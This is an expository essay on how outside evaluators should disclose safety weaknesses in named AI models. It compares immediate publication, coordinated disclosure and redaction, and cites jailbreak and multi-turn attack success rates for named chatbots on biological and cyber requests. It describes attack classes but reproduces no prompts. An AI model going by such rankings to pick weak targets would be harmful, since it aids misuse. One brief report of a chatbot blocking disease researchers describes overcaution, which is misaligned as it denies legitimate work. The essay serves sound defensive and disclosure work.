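# How outside evaluators should disclose safety weaknesses in named AI models

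## What outside testers find, and what they can reveal

Third-party evaluators are people and organisations outside an AI company that test the company's models, with or without its cooperation. Some test whether a model provides help it should not, such as guidance that would bring someone closer to a biological weapon, or working tools for breaking into computer systems. A finding is evidence that a named model protects poorly against such requests. The developer can use a finding to repair the model, and customers, regulators and other researchers can use it to judge the model, but an attacker can also use it to decide which model to try.

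Evaluators, developers and governments disagree about how much of a finding to publish, and when. An evaluator can publish everything at once. It can tell the developer first and publish later, as is common in software security. Or it can publish the result and withhold the dangerous details. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risk, took the second approach with its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It found that an early variant of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, running without its external biology filters, refused only 2.1% of requests on one test. It told OpenAI, and published after an updated variant had refused them all.

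### Safeguards and capabilities

A safeguard is anything that stops a model from giving dangerous help. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, lists the main ones against biological misuse. Developers can filter detailed protocols for engineering pathogens out of the training data, and they can train the model to refuse dangerous requests. These are model-level safeguards because they change the model itself. Developers can also add system-level safeguards around the model. They can run separate programs, usually called classifiers, that check each request and answer and block the dangerous ones. They can also monitor accounts for suspicious patterns over time and limit who gets access. Developers use much the same refusals, filters and monitors against cyber misuse.

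All of these safeguards miss some harmful requests. Dangerous biology overlaps with dual-use research, legitimate work whose results could also cause harm, so a filter strict enough to catch everything would also block much ordinary science. Developers therefore combine several safeguards and hope that they do not all fail on the same request. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when given ten attempts.

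Stacking safeguards works less well for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer's classifiers and account monitoring run on its own servers, so they don't cover downloaded copies, and users can train those copies to stop refusing requests. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, which summarises the 2026 edition of the international report, notes that misuse of these models is also harder to trace.

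A dangerous capability is something harmful a model can do when nothing holds it back, and safeguards determine how much of that reaches a user. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) consider the four combinations of capability and safeguard. A model with no dangerous capability and firm refusals poses minimal risk. A model that lacks the capability but answers dangerous requests may still be safe to release, though its developer needs to fix the refusals before the next, stronger model. A model with the capability and firm refusals may be fit for use through the developer's own servers, but not for open release. If a model has the capability and its refusals are weak, Bowen and colleagues want stronger measures before any deployment. A finding that a model answers dangerous biology questions could therefore describe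 either a fairly harmless model or the worst of the four cases.

Telling these cases apart takes more than one kind of test. *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, distinguishes between capability evaluations, safeguard evaluations, and uplift studies. Uplift is what an attacker can do with a model beyond what other available tools already allow. Uplift studies compare people working with an AI model to people working without it. According to NTI, none of the three kinds of test measures biological risk directly.

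### Plain requests and jailbreaks

The simplest failure is a model answering a dangerous question asked in ordinary words. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) measured this in *BioTIER* for 52 models from ten developers. They asked every model 398 expert-written biology questions, ten times each, all of which a model should refuse to answer for a general user. A jury of three smaller language models then judged whether each reply contained the substance of what was asked. The share of correct refusals ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

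This test counts any answer, even a wrong or useless one, so Marshall and colleagues read their figures as an upper bound on access to information and make no claim about uplift. *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark that grades replies by how far someone could act on them, found that models gave partial technical information much more often than complete procedures.

Other models refuse a harmful request when asked plainly but comply when the tester uses a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. Finding one usually takes red-teaming, in which the tester plays the attacker and adapts to what the model does. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes red-teaming from benchmark testing by this adversarial setting. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, sets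 the threshold at more than three quarters of the requests in a domain. It measures a model's robustness by how much money an attacker would spend to find such a jailbreak with FAR.AI's tools. In July 2026 the cost for Grok 4.5 was $58 across every domain tested. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one for either model would cost more than $14,000.

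A good score on one test is weak evidence of a good score on the other. Marshall and colleagues did not try jailbreaks, so a model near the top of their ranking could still be easy to jailbreak. The two tests are also less distinct than their labels suggest. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tested AI agents on biology tasks, found that refusals depend more on a request's wording than on its underlying biology, so a refusal rate depends partly on how the evaluator phrased the requests.

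The distinction matters a lot for disclosure because an evaluator can keep a jailbreak method secret. When a model answers plain requests, there is hardly any method to withhold, because a reader who knows the model and the topic can just ask.

### Who does the testing

Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, sort evaluators by their independence from the developer and reserve "third-party" for researchers with no contract. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also applies the term to invited outsiders. The broader usage suits disclosure better because both groups hold findings about somebody else's model, though they differ a good deal in what they may do with those findings.

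Contracted testers have the most access to a model but the least freedom to publish what they find. They can get the model before its release, sometimes with the safeguards removed, so they can measure its capabilities and safeguards separately. In return, they accept varying limits on what they publish. SecureBio's published principles say that it controls its methods and write-up. The developer sees the report first and may identify confidential business information for redaction, but has no authority to conceal bad results. METR, another nonprofit evaluator, let the developer redact more in a study on a different subject, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic redacted most of the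 evidence that METR found most informative. Its general reason for not publishing everything is that some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

Uninvited researchers have signed no such agreement and can in principle publish whatever they like, but they have accepted the product's terms of service, which may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection. Longpre and Appel therefore ask developers for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules. Uninvited researchers see only the public product. Researchers who spoke to Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) for *FLARE-AI* often did not know that reporting channels existed, and many jailbreaks end up on social media. Of the 12 reporting systems the paper surveyed, only three let the reporter stay anonymous, and eight coordinated with other organisations.

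Companies also test each other's models. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports tests of major chatbots by Cisco, a networking and security company, with attack success rates of up to 88%. A security vendor can sell more when customers are worried, and a rival developer gains when a competitor looks careless, so readers have more reason than usual to want the evidence. A rival developer also has a reason to be discreet, because flaws often transfer between similar systems, as Longpre and Appel point out, and its own model may have the same one.

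Government testers can pass a finding to security agencies without publishing anything. When they publish, they sometimes leave out the models' names. Bowen and colleagues describe an assessment in which the UK AI Safety Institute reported on four leading models without identifying them. Governments can also act on what they learn. The European Commission's enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act apply from 2 August 2026, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary by the think tank BISI.

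### Seven layers of a finding

An evaluator who asks "should I publish this?" is really asking about seven pieces of information:

1. that a weakness exists in some model
2. which model and version has it
3. the hazard area, such as virology or malicious software
4. the measured rate, for example the share of dangerous questions answered
5. the general class of method, from plain asking to a known family of jailbreak
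6. the exact prompts
7. the harmful outputs

Identifying the tested model takes care because the same model may carry different safeguards on different platforms. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, therefore calls for results for each major deployment. The developers Longpre and colleagues consulted said they need the version, the access channel and the user's location before they can fix anything. The test date also matters. When Marshall and colleagues re-ran four models within weeks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen by 28 percentage points and GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15.

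A hazard area can be as broad as "biology" or so narrow that naming it gives readers a hint. Marshall and colleagues published the names and scores of all 52 models but, for safety, replaced the name of one theme with a code. Most of the models had answered every question in that theme.

Another researcher needs the exact prompts to check the rate, but an attacker would copy them. NTI bars members of its working group from sharing exact prompts, bypass methods, or model-specific vulnerabilities, even in closed meetings. Accurate harmful outputs stay dangerous even after the developer has repaired the model and the prompts that produced them no longer work.

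The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) divides evaluation information among three audiences. The public gets the research question, the general method, the headline results and usually the models tested. Trusted networks of experts and agencies get detailed methods and analysis. Specific vulnerabilities go only to those who need the information to act, such as the developer, until somebody fixes the flaw or a preset period ends (the brief suggests 12 months). The brief's advice on naming models conflicts when a model that is already public has a serious vulnerability. It favours naming public models, but it also says not to publish that a particular model has an exploitable vulnerability that could significantly raise biological risk.

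### Three positions

Full publication means releasing the model's name, the result and the method at once, without waiting for a repair. Coordinated disclosure means reporting the finding privately, withholding it from the public for a set period (an embargo) while the developer works on a repair, and then publishing it. A coordinator, a neutral body that alerts every affected developer, sometimes manages the embargo. Redaction means publishing the finding but withholding some details permanently or indefinitely. Vetted people may still get those details under set conditions, which is called managed access.

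| Position | Public, first day | Developer, first day | Public, later | Withheld from the public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full publication | Weakness, model, hazard area, rate, class of method, exact prompts | The same, with no head start | Nothing further | At most the harmful outputs |
| Coordinated disclosure | Nothing | All seven layers | Everything up to the exact prompts, after a repair or at a deadline | The harmful outputs |
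| Redaction | Weakness, model, hazard area, rate, class of method in broad terms | All seven layers | Nothing further by default | Exact prompts and harmful outputs, except under managed access |

An evaluator can combine these positions, for example by waiting for a repair and then still withholding the prompts, because coordinated disclosure mainly governs when to publish and redaction governs what to publish. Considering the positions separately makes it easier to see which argument supports which part of a combined policy.

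### Model A and Model B

Suppose an uninvited evaluator asks two models 200 plainly worded, high-risk biology questions. Model A is closed and runs only on its developer's servers. Model B is open-weight, and people have been downloading it for months. Each model answers 60 of the questions.

That is a rate of 30%. If the questions are a fair sample of their kind, the true rate for each model is probably between about 24% and 36%. The evaluator does not know whether the 60 answers are correct, or whether they would add to what an attacker can already do. The models may have answered different questions, and the 60 answers may be concentrated in one topic. The count also depends on the number of tries, since a model that refuses a question at first may answer it on the third try.

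Under full publication, the evaluator posts a report on the first day that names both models, gives each one's result of 60 out of 200, and includes the questions, though it may leave out the answers. The two developers see the report at the same time as everyone else.

Before publishing anything, an evaluator that follows coordinated disclosure sends each developer the questions, the answers, the model version, the access channel, the dates of testing and the date on which it will publish. Developer A can change what runs on its servers, while Developer B can release a better-protected version but can't recall or repair the copies people already have. The evaluator may therefore also write to the companies that host Model B for others.

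With redaction, the evaluator publishes a report on the first day that names both models and gives the subject only as "biology". The report also includes the two rates and says that the evaluator asked the questions directly. The developers get the full file, and vetted researchers can apply to see it. The evaluator still has to decide whether to disclose how many of the 60 questions both models failed. Disclosing a large overlap would help both developers, but it would also suggest to everyone else that there is one topic worth looking for.

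## The case for publishing everything at once

Software researchers have argued about full publication, which they call full disclosure, since the 1990s. Its strictest form, as a former advocate describes it in Computerwoche's *The full disclosure debate*, includes publishing even bugs that the vendor has not heard about and that nobody can defend against yet. Much of this publishing happened on Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993, where vendors, system administrators and attackers could all read a post at the same time.

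### Why researchers stopped keeping bugs secret

In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2007) recalls that researchers used to report flaws to vendors in private. Vendors ignored the reports, and some threatened to sue if the researchers told anybody else. Researchers then tried announcing that a flaw existed without giving the details. Vendors called these flaws "theoretical" and ignored them until somebody built a working attack, then patched them very quickly. According to Schneier, vendors only started fixing flaws routinely once researchers published complete details.

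This is a participant's account and not a study, and vendors disagreed with it. In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy" and said everyone would be safer if researchers stopped arming hackers. In *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, Schneier (2001) accused Microsoft of leading an effort to restrict the flow of security information. In 2005 Cisco clashed with the researcher Michael Lynn over his talk about its routers at Black Hat, a security conference. *Schneier on Ciscogate* (b2fxxx, 2005) reprints Schneier's complaint about what happens to consumers when companies can censor information about their own products.

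### Four arguments

Schneier's main argument is economic. A flaw mostly hurts the vendor's customers, so the vendor has little reason to pay for a fix and treats the flaw as a public-relations problem. Publication makes that problem worse, which gives the vendor a reason to act. An AI developer has even less reason to fix a flaw that enables biological misuse, because the people harmed in an attack may never have used the model or bought anything from the company.

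Researchers may not have to publish for this to work. Schneier concedes that threatening to publish is almost as good as publishing. *"Faux" Disclosure* (2006), a reply to him on the Shostack + Friends Blog, goes further and credits the threat itself, together with its expected effect on customers. If that is right, researchers must be able to publish in full and must sometimes do so, but they don't have to do it every time.

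Users and buyers who know about a flaw can switch the feature off, buy something else or demand a fix. "Secrecy prevents people from accurately assessing their own risk," Schneier writes, and he objects to a world in which "companies can sell me software they know is full of holes". *Anti hacking method of full disclosure under attack*, whose authors also wrote the security manual *Hacking Exposed*, adds that the manual's readers used published flaws to persuade managers to take security seriously.

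Publication also lets other researchers check a claim. At Black Hat in 2006, Dave Maynor and Jon Ellch presented an attack that took over an Apple laptop in under a minute. Because they showed it on video and used third-party wireless hardware, the audience could not easily tell how much of the problem was Apple's. Schneier (2006), in *Faux Disclosure*, recommended an essay that described this as disclosing a vulnerability without really disclosing it.

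Finally, attackers may already know about a flaw. Under full disclosure, they learn of it at the same time as everyone else, "unless, of course, they knew about it beforehand", as Schneier puts it. If they did, secrecy only kept the defenders ignorant. The strength of this argument depends on how likely it is that attackers already knew, which a researcher has to judge separately for each flaw.

### Does publication speed up repairs?

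The first of the four arguments is the easiest to test. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues combined records from the CERT Coordination Center, which passes reports of flaws to vendors, with records from SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. Using a hazard model, they estimated that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. If that likelihood stayed constant over time, an average wait of 100 days would fall to a little over 40. In an earlier version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), the same team estimated that instant disclosure brought patches almost 29 days sooner.

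Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and more slowly to flaws that CERT had not disclosed. The second result slightly weakens the case for full publication, because some of the speed may have come from CERT's role as coordinator. The 2006 paper suggests that CERT had better lines of communication with vendors and that they found its analysis useful.

Researchers do not choose at random which flaws to make public, so it is hard to compare how quickly vendors patch public and privately reported ones. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post, reanalyses data from 2001 to 2003 that Arora's team had shared. In the raw figures, vendors patched privately reported flaws sooner than public ones, perhaps because researchers tended to report the worst flaws privately. After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blogger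 concluded that private reporting made patches take 35% longer on average, about 90% longer for minor flaws and 13% longer for severe ones.

That would matter a lot here, since help with a biological weapon is about as severe as a flaw gets. But the printed model does not seem to support the conclusion. In a model of this type, a positive effect means faster patching, and the average effect of private reporting is positive. Either the blogger mislabelled the variable or the adjusted result has the same direction as the raw one. The model also fits the data poorly, as the blogger admits. It is safer to treat the post as a warning about the data than as a second estimate.

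Arora and colleagues' result probably carries over to AI in direction but not in size. AI developers dislike bad press too, and they can change a filter on their own servers without waiting for customers to install anything. But fixing a safeguard is less clear-cut than releasing a software patch, because a safeguard can improve on one topic and get worse on another. Publicity could also push a developer into blocking too much. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, although nothing links that to a published finding. Arora and colleagues' study also measured how fast vendors worked, not how many attacks happened in the meantime.

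For AI models, the evidence that private warnings are not enough is anecdotal. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, tested a chatbot under a confidentiality agreement. The company then added safety measures that he considered inadequate, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's staff kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release, but the company lowered the model's risk rating that autumn. Executives reportedly also worried about blocking health researchers. Both companies seem to have acted like the vendors Schneier describes, who knew about their flaws and did too little, but two cases cannot show how common this is.

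### Cisco's tests of named chatbots

In July 2026 Constantin, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that Cisco researchers had got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to give information about biological weapons within five turns of conversation. The 88% success rate in the headline matches the highest result in *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which Cisco had published two months earlier. That report covers many kinds of harmful request, from hate speech to murder, so the 88% is almost certainly not a bioweapons rate. It is also the result for Grok 4.1 Fast, which isn't one of the three chatbots in the story.

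Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models from five developers. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. Separately, they made 6,986 attempts, spread over 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. These are some of the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | Single prompts | Adaptive conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
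| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Conley and Chang give no separate rate for biological weapons, so the July tests have no known success rate for biological requests. Most of the narrow categories they report are based on five adaptive attacks per model, so one lucky attempt moves a model's score by 20 percentage points.

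Even Cisco, which names models freely, stops short of full publication. It published the models' names, the rates and the broad types of method, but the report contains no prompts or harmful outputs. Conley and Chang do not say whether Cisco warned the developers first.

Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley, announcing Cisco's public leaderboard of models, say they want organisations to be able to compare models before deploying them. The two Grok rows, for example, show that turning reasoning on roughly halved the attack success rate in adaptive conversations. A customer can turn reasoning on today without seeing any of the attack prompts.

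Buyers should still read the numbers with care, because they compare models under attack and do not estimate how often ordinary users get harmful answers. Cisco deliberately included prompts with high success rates and tested the models without the filters that products usually add. Chang responds in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that such guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it".

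Cisco also has a commercial interest in the findings, which help inform AI Defense, a security product it sells (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Its earlier study of open-weight models, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), recommends "professional AI security solutions". In November 2026, *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic's Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (Chang and Varakantam, 2026) announced a tie with Anthropic, whose models had done fairly well in the May tests. None of this shows that the scores are wrong, but an outsider who wanted to rule that out would have to rerun the tests, which requires the prompts.

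### Jailbreaks posted in public

Individual jailbreakers come closer to publishing everything. On social media and forums, they name the model and often show part of its reply, and some include the prompt. One poster shared results for a single jailbreak that worked on models from several companies.

Longpre and colleagues consider some public posts about model weaknesses irresponsible, but they put part of the blame on the reporting channels. A developer may have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. The forms they surveyed have between 7 and 53 fields. Google's reward programme for security flaws sends reports of harmful content to a separate channel. Someone whose jailbreak works on several companies' models has to report it to each of them, whereas one public post reaches them all.

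Many people who go public leave something out, and developers can then dispute what remains. Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, published in the New York Times in April 2026, describes more than a dozen conversations that scientists had shared with the newspaper. It names the chatbots and summarises some of their answers. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, supplied conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude but withheld others he considered too dangerous to share. According to SFist's *Scientists say AI bots gave them advice on creating biological weapons* (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

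A newspaper reader cannot settle this, because the conversations that would best test the companies' claim are probably the ones Esvelt withheld. The companies' reply resembles that of the old software vendors, who called reported flaws "theoretical". A software researcher could end that argument by publishing a working attack for others to run on their own machines, but nobody can safely do the equivalent with a pathogen.

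Fuller evidence helps only up to a point. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* documents dialogues with three named models from 2024 and judges the instructions accurate. This removes any doubt about whether the models answered, but the companies' objection is about uplift, and publishing every prompt and output would not settle that.

### What attackers would gain

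The main objection to full publication is that exact prompts and harmful outputs help attackers a great deal but do little for users. A hospital choosing an AI model has good reason to ask how easily the model gives dangerous answers, but it doesn't need the answers themselves.

In software, the administrator who read Bugtraq was often a likely victim and could use the technical details to protect their own machines. The likely victims of biological misuse are members of the public, who can't protect themselves from somebody else's chatbot by switching to a safer one. A few defenders could use the prompts, such as a company that runs an open-weight model behind its own filter and wants to test the filter, but they are few enough that an evaluator could send them the prompts privately.

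Advocates of publication can answer that attackers already know how to get past safeguards, and there is decent evidence for this. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco's Talos intelligence group studied prompt histories that hackers had accidentally left exposed online, and found the hackers easily getting past the safeguards of mostly closed models. The Decoder reported that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, and that some got step-by-step guides.

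But this shows only that attackers know models are weak and can often get around safeguards, not that they know a particular jailbreak. Going by FAR.AI's cost estimates, a published universal jailbreak would have saved an attacker very little on Grok 4.5 and far more on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The need to check claims is a better reason to release prompts, and the Cisco case shows that it is a real one. Still, a handful of competent researchers can do the checking, and a public post is not the only way to reach them. Applied to the seven layers of a finding, the arguments come out like this:

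| Layer | Best argument for releasing it | What weakens that argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A weakness exists in some model | Attackers already assume it | On its own it helps nobody choose a model |
| Model and version | Puts pressure on the developer and lets buyers compare | Attackers can compare too |
| Hazard area | Buyers can judge whether it concerns them | A narrow topic is a hint |
| Measured rate | Makes the finding harder to dismiss | Misleads readers who don't know what counted as success |
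| General class of method | Other developers can test their own models | A new class may be news to attackers |
| Exact prompts | Others can rerun the test | Vetted researchers can do that privately |
| Harmful outputs | Experts can judge whether the answers are accurate | They can do so privately, and the outputs stay dangerous after a repair |

In the example of Model A and Model B, publishing the two names, the word "biology" and the result of 60 out of 200 would be enough to embarrass both developers and inform their customers. Adding the 200 questions would let anyone rerun the test, but it would also give every reader a list of high-risk questions, and each model is known to answer 60 of them.

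## The case for telling the developer first and publishing later

The exact prompts behind a finding are most useful to the developer, which can use them to reproduce and fix the weakness. Under coordinated disclosure, the reporter gives the developer these prompts first, along with a publication date. Setting that date addresses Schneier's complaint that vendors ignored private reports.

### From private report to public advisory

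The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University helps researchers report software flaws, for example when a vendor doesn't answer. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, a case begins when a researcher reports the flaw privately and asks for help. CERT/CC tries to verify the report, decides whether to take the case, and then contacts the vendor.

A vendor that takes the report seriously acknowledges it, reproduces the flaw and writes a patch. CERT/CC then publishes an advisory telling users about the flaw. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the reporter gets credit unless they don't want it. The vendor can add a statement, which CERT/CC posts even if the vendor disputes CERT/CC's assessment. AI developers also dispute findings, as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did with the conversations in the New York Times, and readers could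 judge such disputes more easily if both accounts were published together.

Some vendors never respond to reports, but they can't keep a flaw secret by staying silent, because CERT/CC publishes 45 days after the first report whether or not a patch exists. Anthropic, whose Claude models now find large numbers of flaws in other people's software, has a similar policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. It aims to bring in an outside coordinator if the software's maintainers haven't responded within 15 days, and to publish when the disclosure deadline passes. Maintainers who are making progress on a fix can ask for 14 more days.

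The timetable is shorter if attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic then aims for seven days, with a possible seven-day extension, and CERT/CC will usually publish early too. An AI evaluator would find this rule hard to apply, because the evidence that someone has misused a closed chatbot is mostly in the developer's own logs, and the evaluator may never learn of it.

### How long vendors get

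Project Zero is a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software. In November 2026, it and Anthropic announced shorter deadlines three days apart.

| Policy | Time before publication | Extra time after a patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CERT/CC | 45 days, open to negotiation | No set period |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | 30 days |
| Project Zero, since 13 November 2026 | 90 days, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 | None |
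| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 90 days | 45 days before full technical details |
| Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | 30 days before full technical details |

The extra 30 days in Project Zero's old policy gave users time to install the patch. They began when the patch was released, according to the notice that Project Zero (2019) sent to vendors. If a vendor patched a flaw on day 10, Project Zero published on day 40, and if it patched on day 85, Project Zero published on day 115. Under the new rule, both flaws become public on day 90, which for now gives the faster vendor's users longer to update.

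AI prompted the change. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that attackers now find and exploit flaws faster, and that several parties are more likely to find the same one. Attackers can also work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so delaying publication after the patch protects hardly anyone. Project Zero finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, which leaves it little time to negotiate over each one. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also cites rediscovery, and adds that AI can help write the fixes. Neither source gives a figure for how often rediscovery happens.

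If an attacker has a chance p of independently finding a flaw within 90 days, and the daily risk is constant, the chance within T days is 1 − (1 − p)^(T/90). When p is 10%, cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30 lowers the risk to about 3.5%. But if AI raises p to 50%, the risk over 30 days is about 21%, twice the original 90-day risk. These values of p are invented, but they show that a shorter embargo can be riskier than the longer one it replaced if attackers get better at finding flaws.

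Immediate publication still isn't safer, since it tells every attacker about an unpatched flaw. Vendors made this point when Project Zero consulted them. They also worried that a harsh deadline would make vendors handle Project Zero's reports before more serious ones from elsewhere, and that those who couldn't meet it might stop trying. Project Zero is therefore shortening its deadline gradually. CERT/CC thinks even 45 days is tough for a large organisation and that a shorter deadline wouldn't really help.

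Anthropic's own figures give some support to CERT/CC. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Some reports may have been recent, and Anthropic may not have heard about every patch. But when it announced the shorter deadlines, Anthropic also said that it had not yet published some serious flaws whose 90 days had run out, and gave their maintainers another 30 days.

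Some maintainers of open-source software have largely given up on embargoes for flaws found with AI. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, called such bugs "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. The kernel project now treats them as public. Coopersmith (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, points to similar views among the maintainers of several DNS servers, the programs that translate internet names into addresses. But the kernel project still asks, in its documentation, that people who report such a bug in public withhold the reproducer, the code that triggers it. This practice is close to redaction, since reporters mention only that they have a reproducer and maintainers can ask for it privately.

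Anthropic sets a shorter deadline for severe flaws. Project Zero gives every flaw the same deadline, because severity affects how much harm an attack does, not how likely an attacker is to find the flaw. For biological misuse, there is a case for doing the opposite of Anthropic and giving severe findings a longer deadline. The developer should still work fastest on the worst findings, but publishing the method before a repair is most dangerous for those findings, because the likely victims can't protect themselves.

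### Why the date gives the reporter leverage

A reporter with no deadline has to keep persuading the vendor to act. Once the reporter sets a date, the vendor knows that the flaw will become public whatever it does, and it can control only whether a patch is ready by then. Arora and colleagues found that disclosure speeds up patches, which suggests that vendors care about having one ready. The threat works because CERT/CC and Project Zero regularly publish at the deadline, even when the vendor objects.

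CERT/CC also presents its deadline as a way to restrain researchers by giving them a reason to wait before publishing. In its experience, people who find flaws and see no responsible way to disclose them often feel they have to go public to force the vendor to act.

Project Zero has now removed one of the main ways to delay publication. Under the old policy, it often had to contact a vendor several times to agree on whether a flaw was fixed. Silvanovich says the team will still track repairs but will publish on the same day whether or not the repair is finished. AI developers and evaluators could argue even longer about whether a weakness is fixed, because a safeguard that blocks the reported prompt may still let through a slightly different one.

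An embargo can still allow some early disclosure. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announced each finding within about a week of reporting it to the vendor. Willis (2025), writing for the team, said it would share the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires. The main aim was to alert companies that build the affected software into their own products, so they would be ready to pass on the fix. CyberScoop noted that the early notice might also put public pressure on vendors. Project Zero still withheld technical details and attack code until the deadline, as iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements* reports. Silvanovich's 2026 announcement doesn't mention the trial.

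An early notice would reveal more about an AI model that answers dangerous questions in plain words than about a web browser, where an attacker would still have to find the flaw.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes a way to put a finding on record without revealing anything about it. Anthropic writes up the flaw in a structured document and computes the document's hash, a string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the document. It publishes the hash before it notifies the maintainers. When the embargo ends, it publishes the document, and anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one. The document includes a hash of the file that demonstrates the attack, not the file itself, so Anthropic can prove which file it had without releasing it.

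An AI evaluator could publish a hash of its prompts, its results and the model's answers before talking to the developer. This would prove that the evaluator didn't change the score afterward, though not that the score was right. An evaluator that planned to withhold the prompts permanently would have to hash them separately, as Anthropic does with its attack files.

### When several vendors share a flaw

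A flaw in a shared component can affect dozens of products. If one vendor patches early, attackers can study the patch and exploit the flaw in the other vendors' products, so the vendors need to agree on a release date. A coordinator can propose one, and a fixed deadline stops the slowest vendor from delaying the others indefinitely.

CERT/CC used to pass messages between vendors and reporters, but its *General Policy Questions* describes a change to a single shared space where they can talk directly. Before publication, CERT/CC shares details with anyone it trusts who can help with the solution, often including vendors whose products turn out to be unaffected. Sharing this widely makes it less likely that an affected vendor hears about the flaw too late, but every extra recipient could leak it.

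Other coordinators are appearing. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had used CERT/CC's platform since 2020. In September 2026 it switched to its own, which better supports cases that involve several parties (Poireault, 2026, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*). The Linux Foundation has launched Akrites, a shared response team for critical open-source software whose founding members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The US government also has a clearinghouse for software flaws, Gold Eagle, though experts think it promises too much (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*).

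The leading AI companies have already agreed to coordinate on flaws in software they all depend on, but they do much less of this for their own models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports of model flaws with competitors, even when the competitors' models plausibly have the same weakness.

### Routing reports about AI models

In 2025, 34 authors proposed a system for reporting flaws in AI, modelled partly on software security. As Longpre and Appel summarise it, the evaluator fills in a standard report that identifies the system and the time of testing, explains how to reproduce the flaw, names the policy it violates, and includes tags that help the developer set priorities. The report also states how often the bad output appears, which software reports don't usually need to do. A developer then can't dismiss the finding just because it tried a prompt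 once and got a refusal. In the example of Model A, the report would give the 60 answers out of 200 and the number of tries per question.

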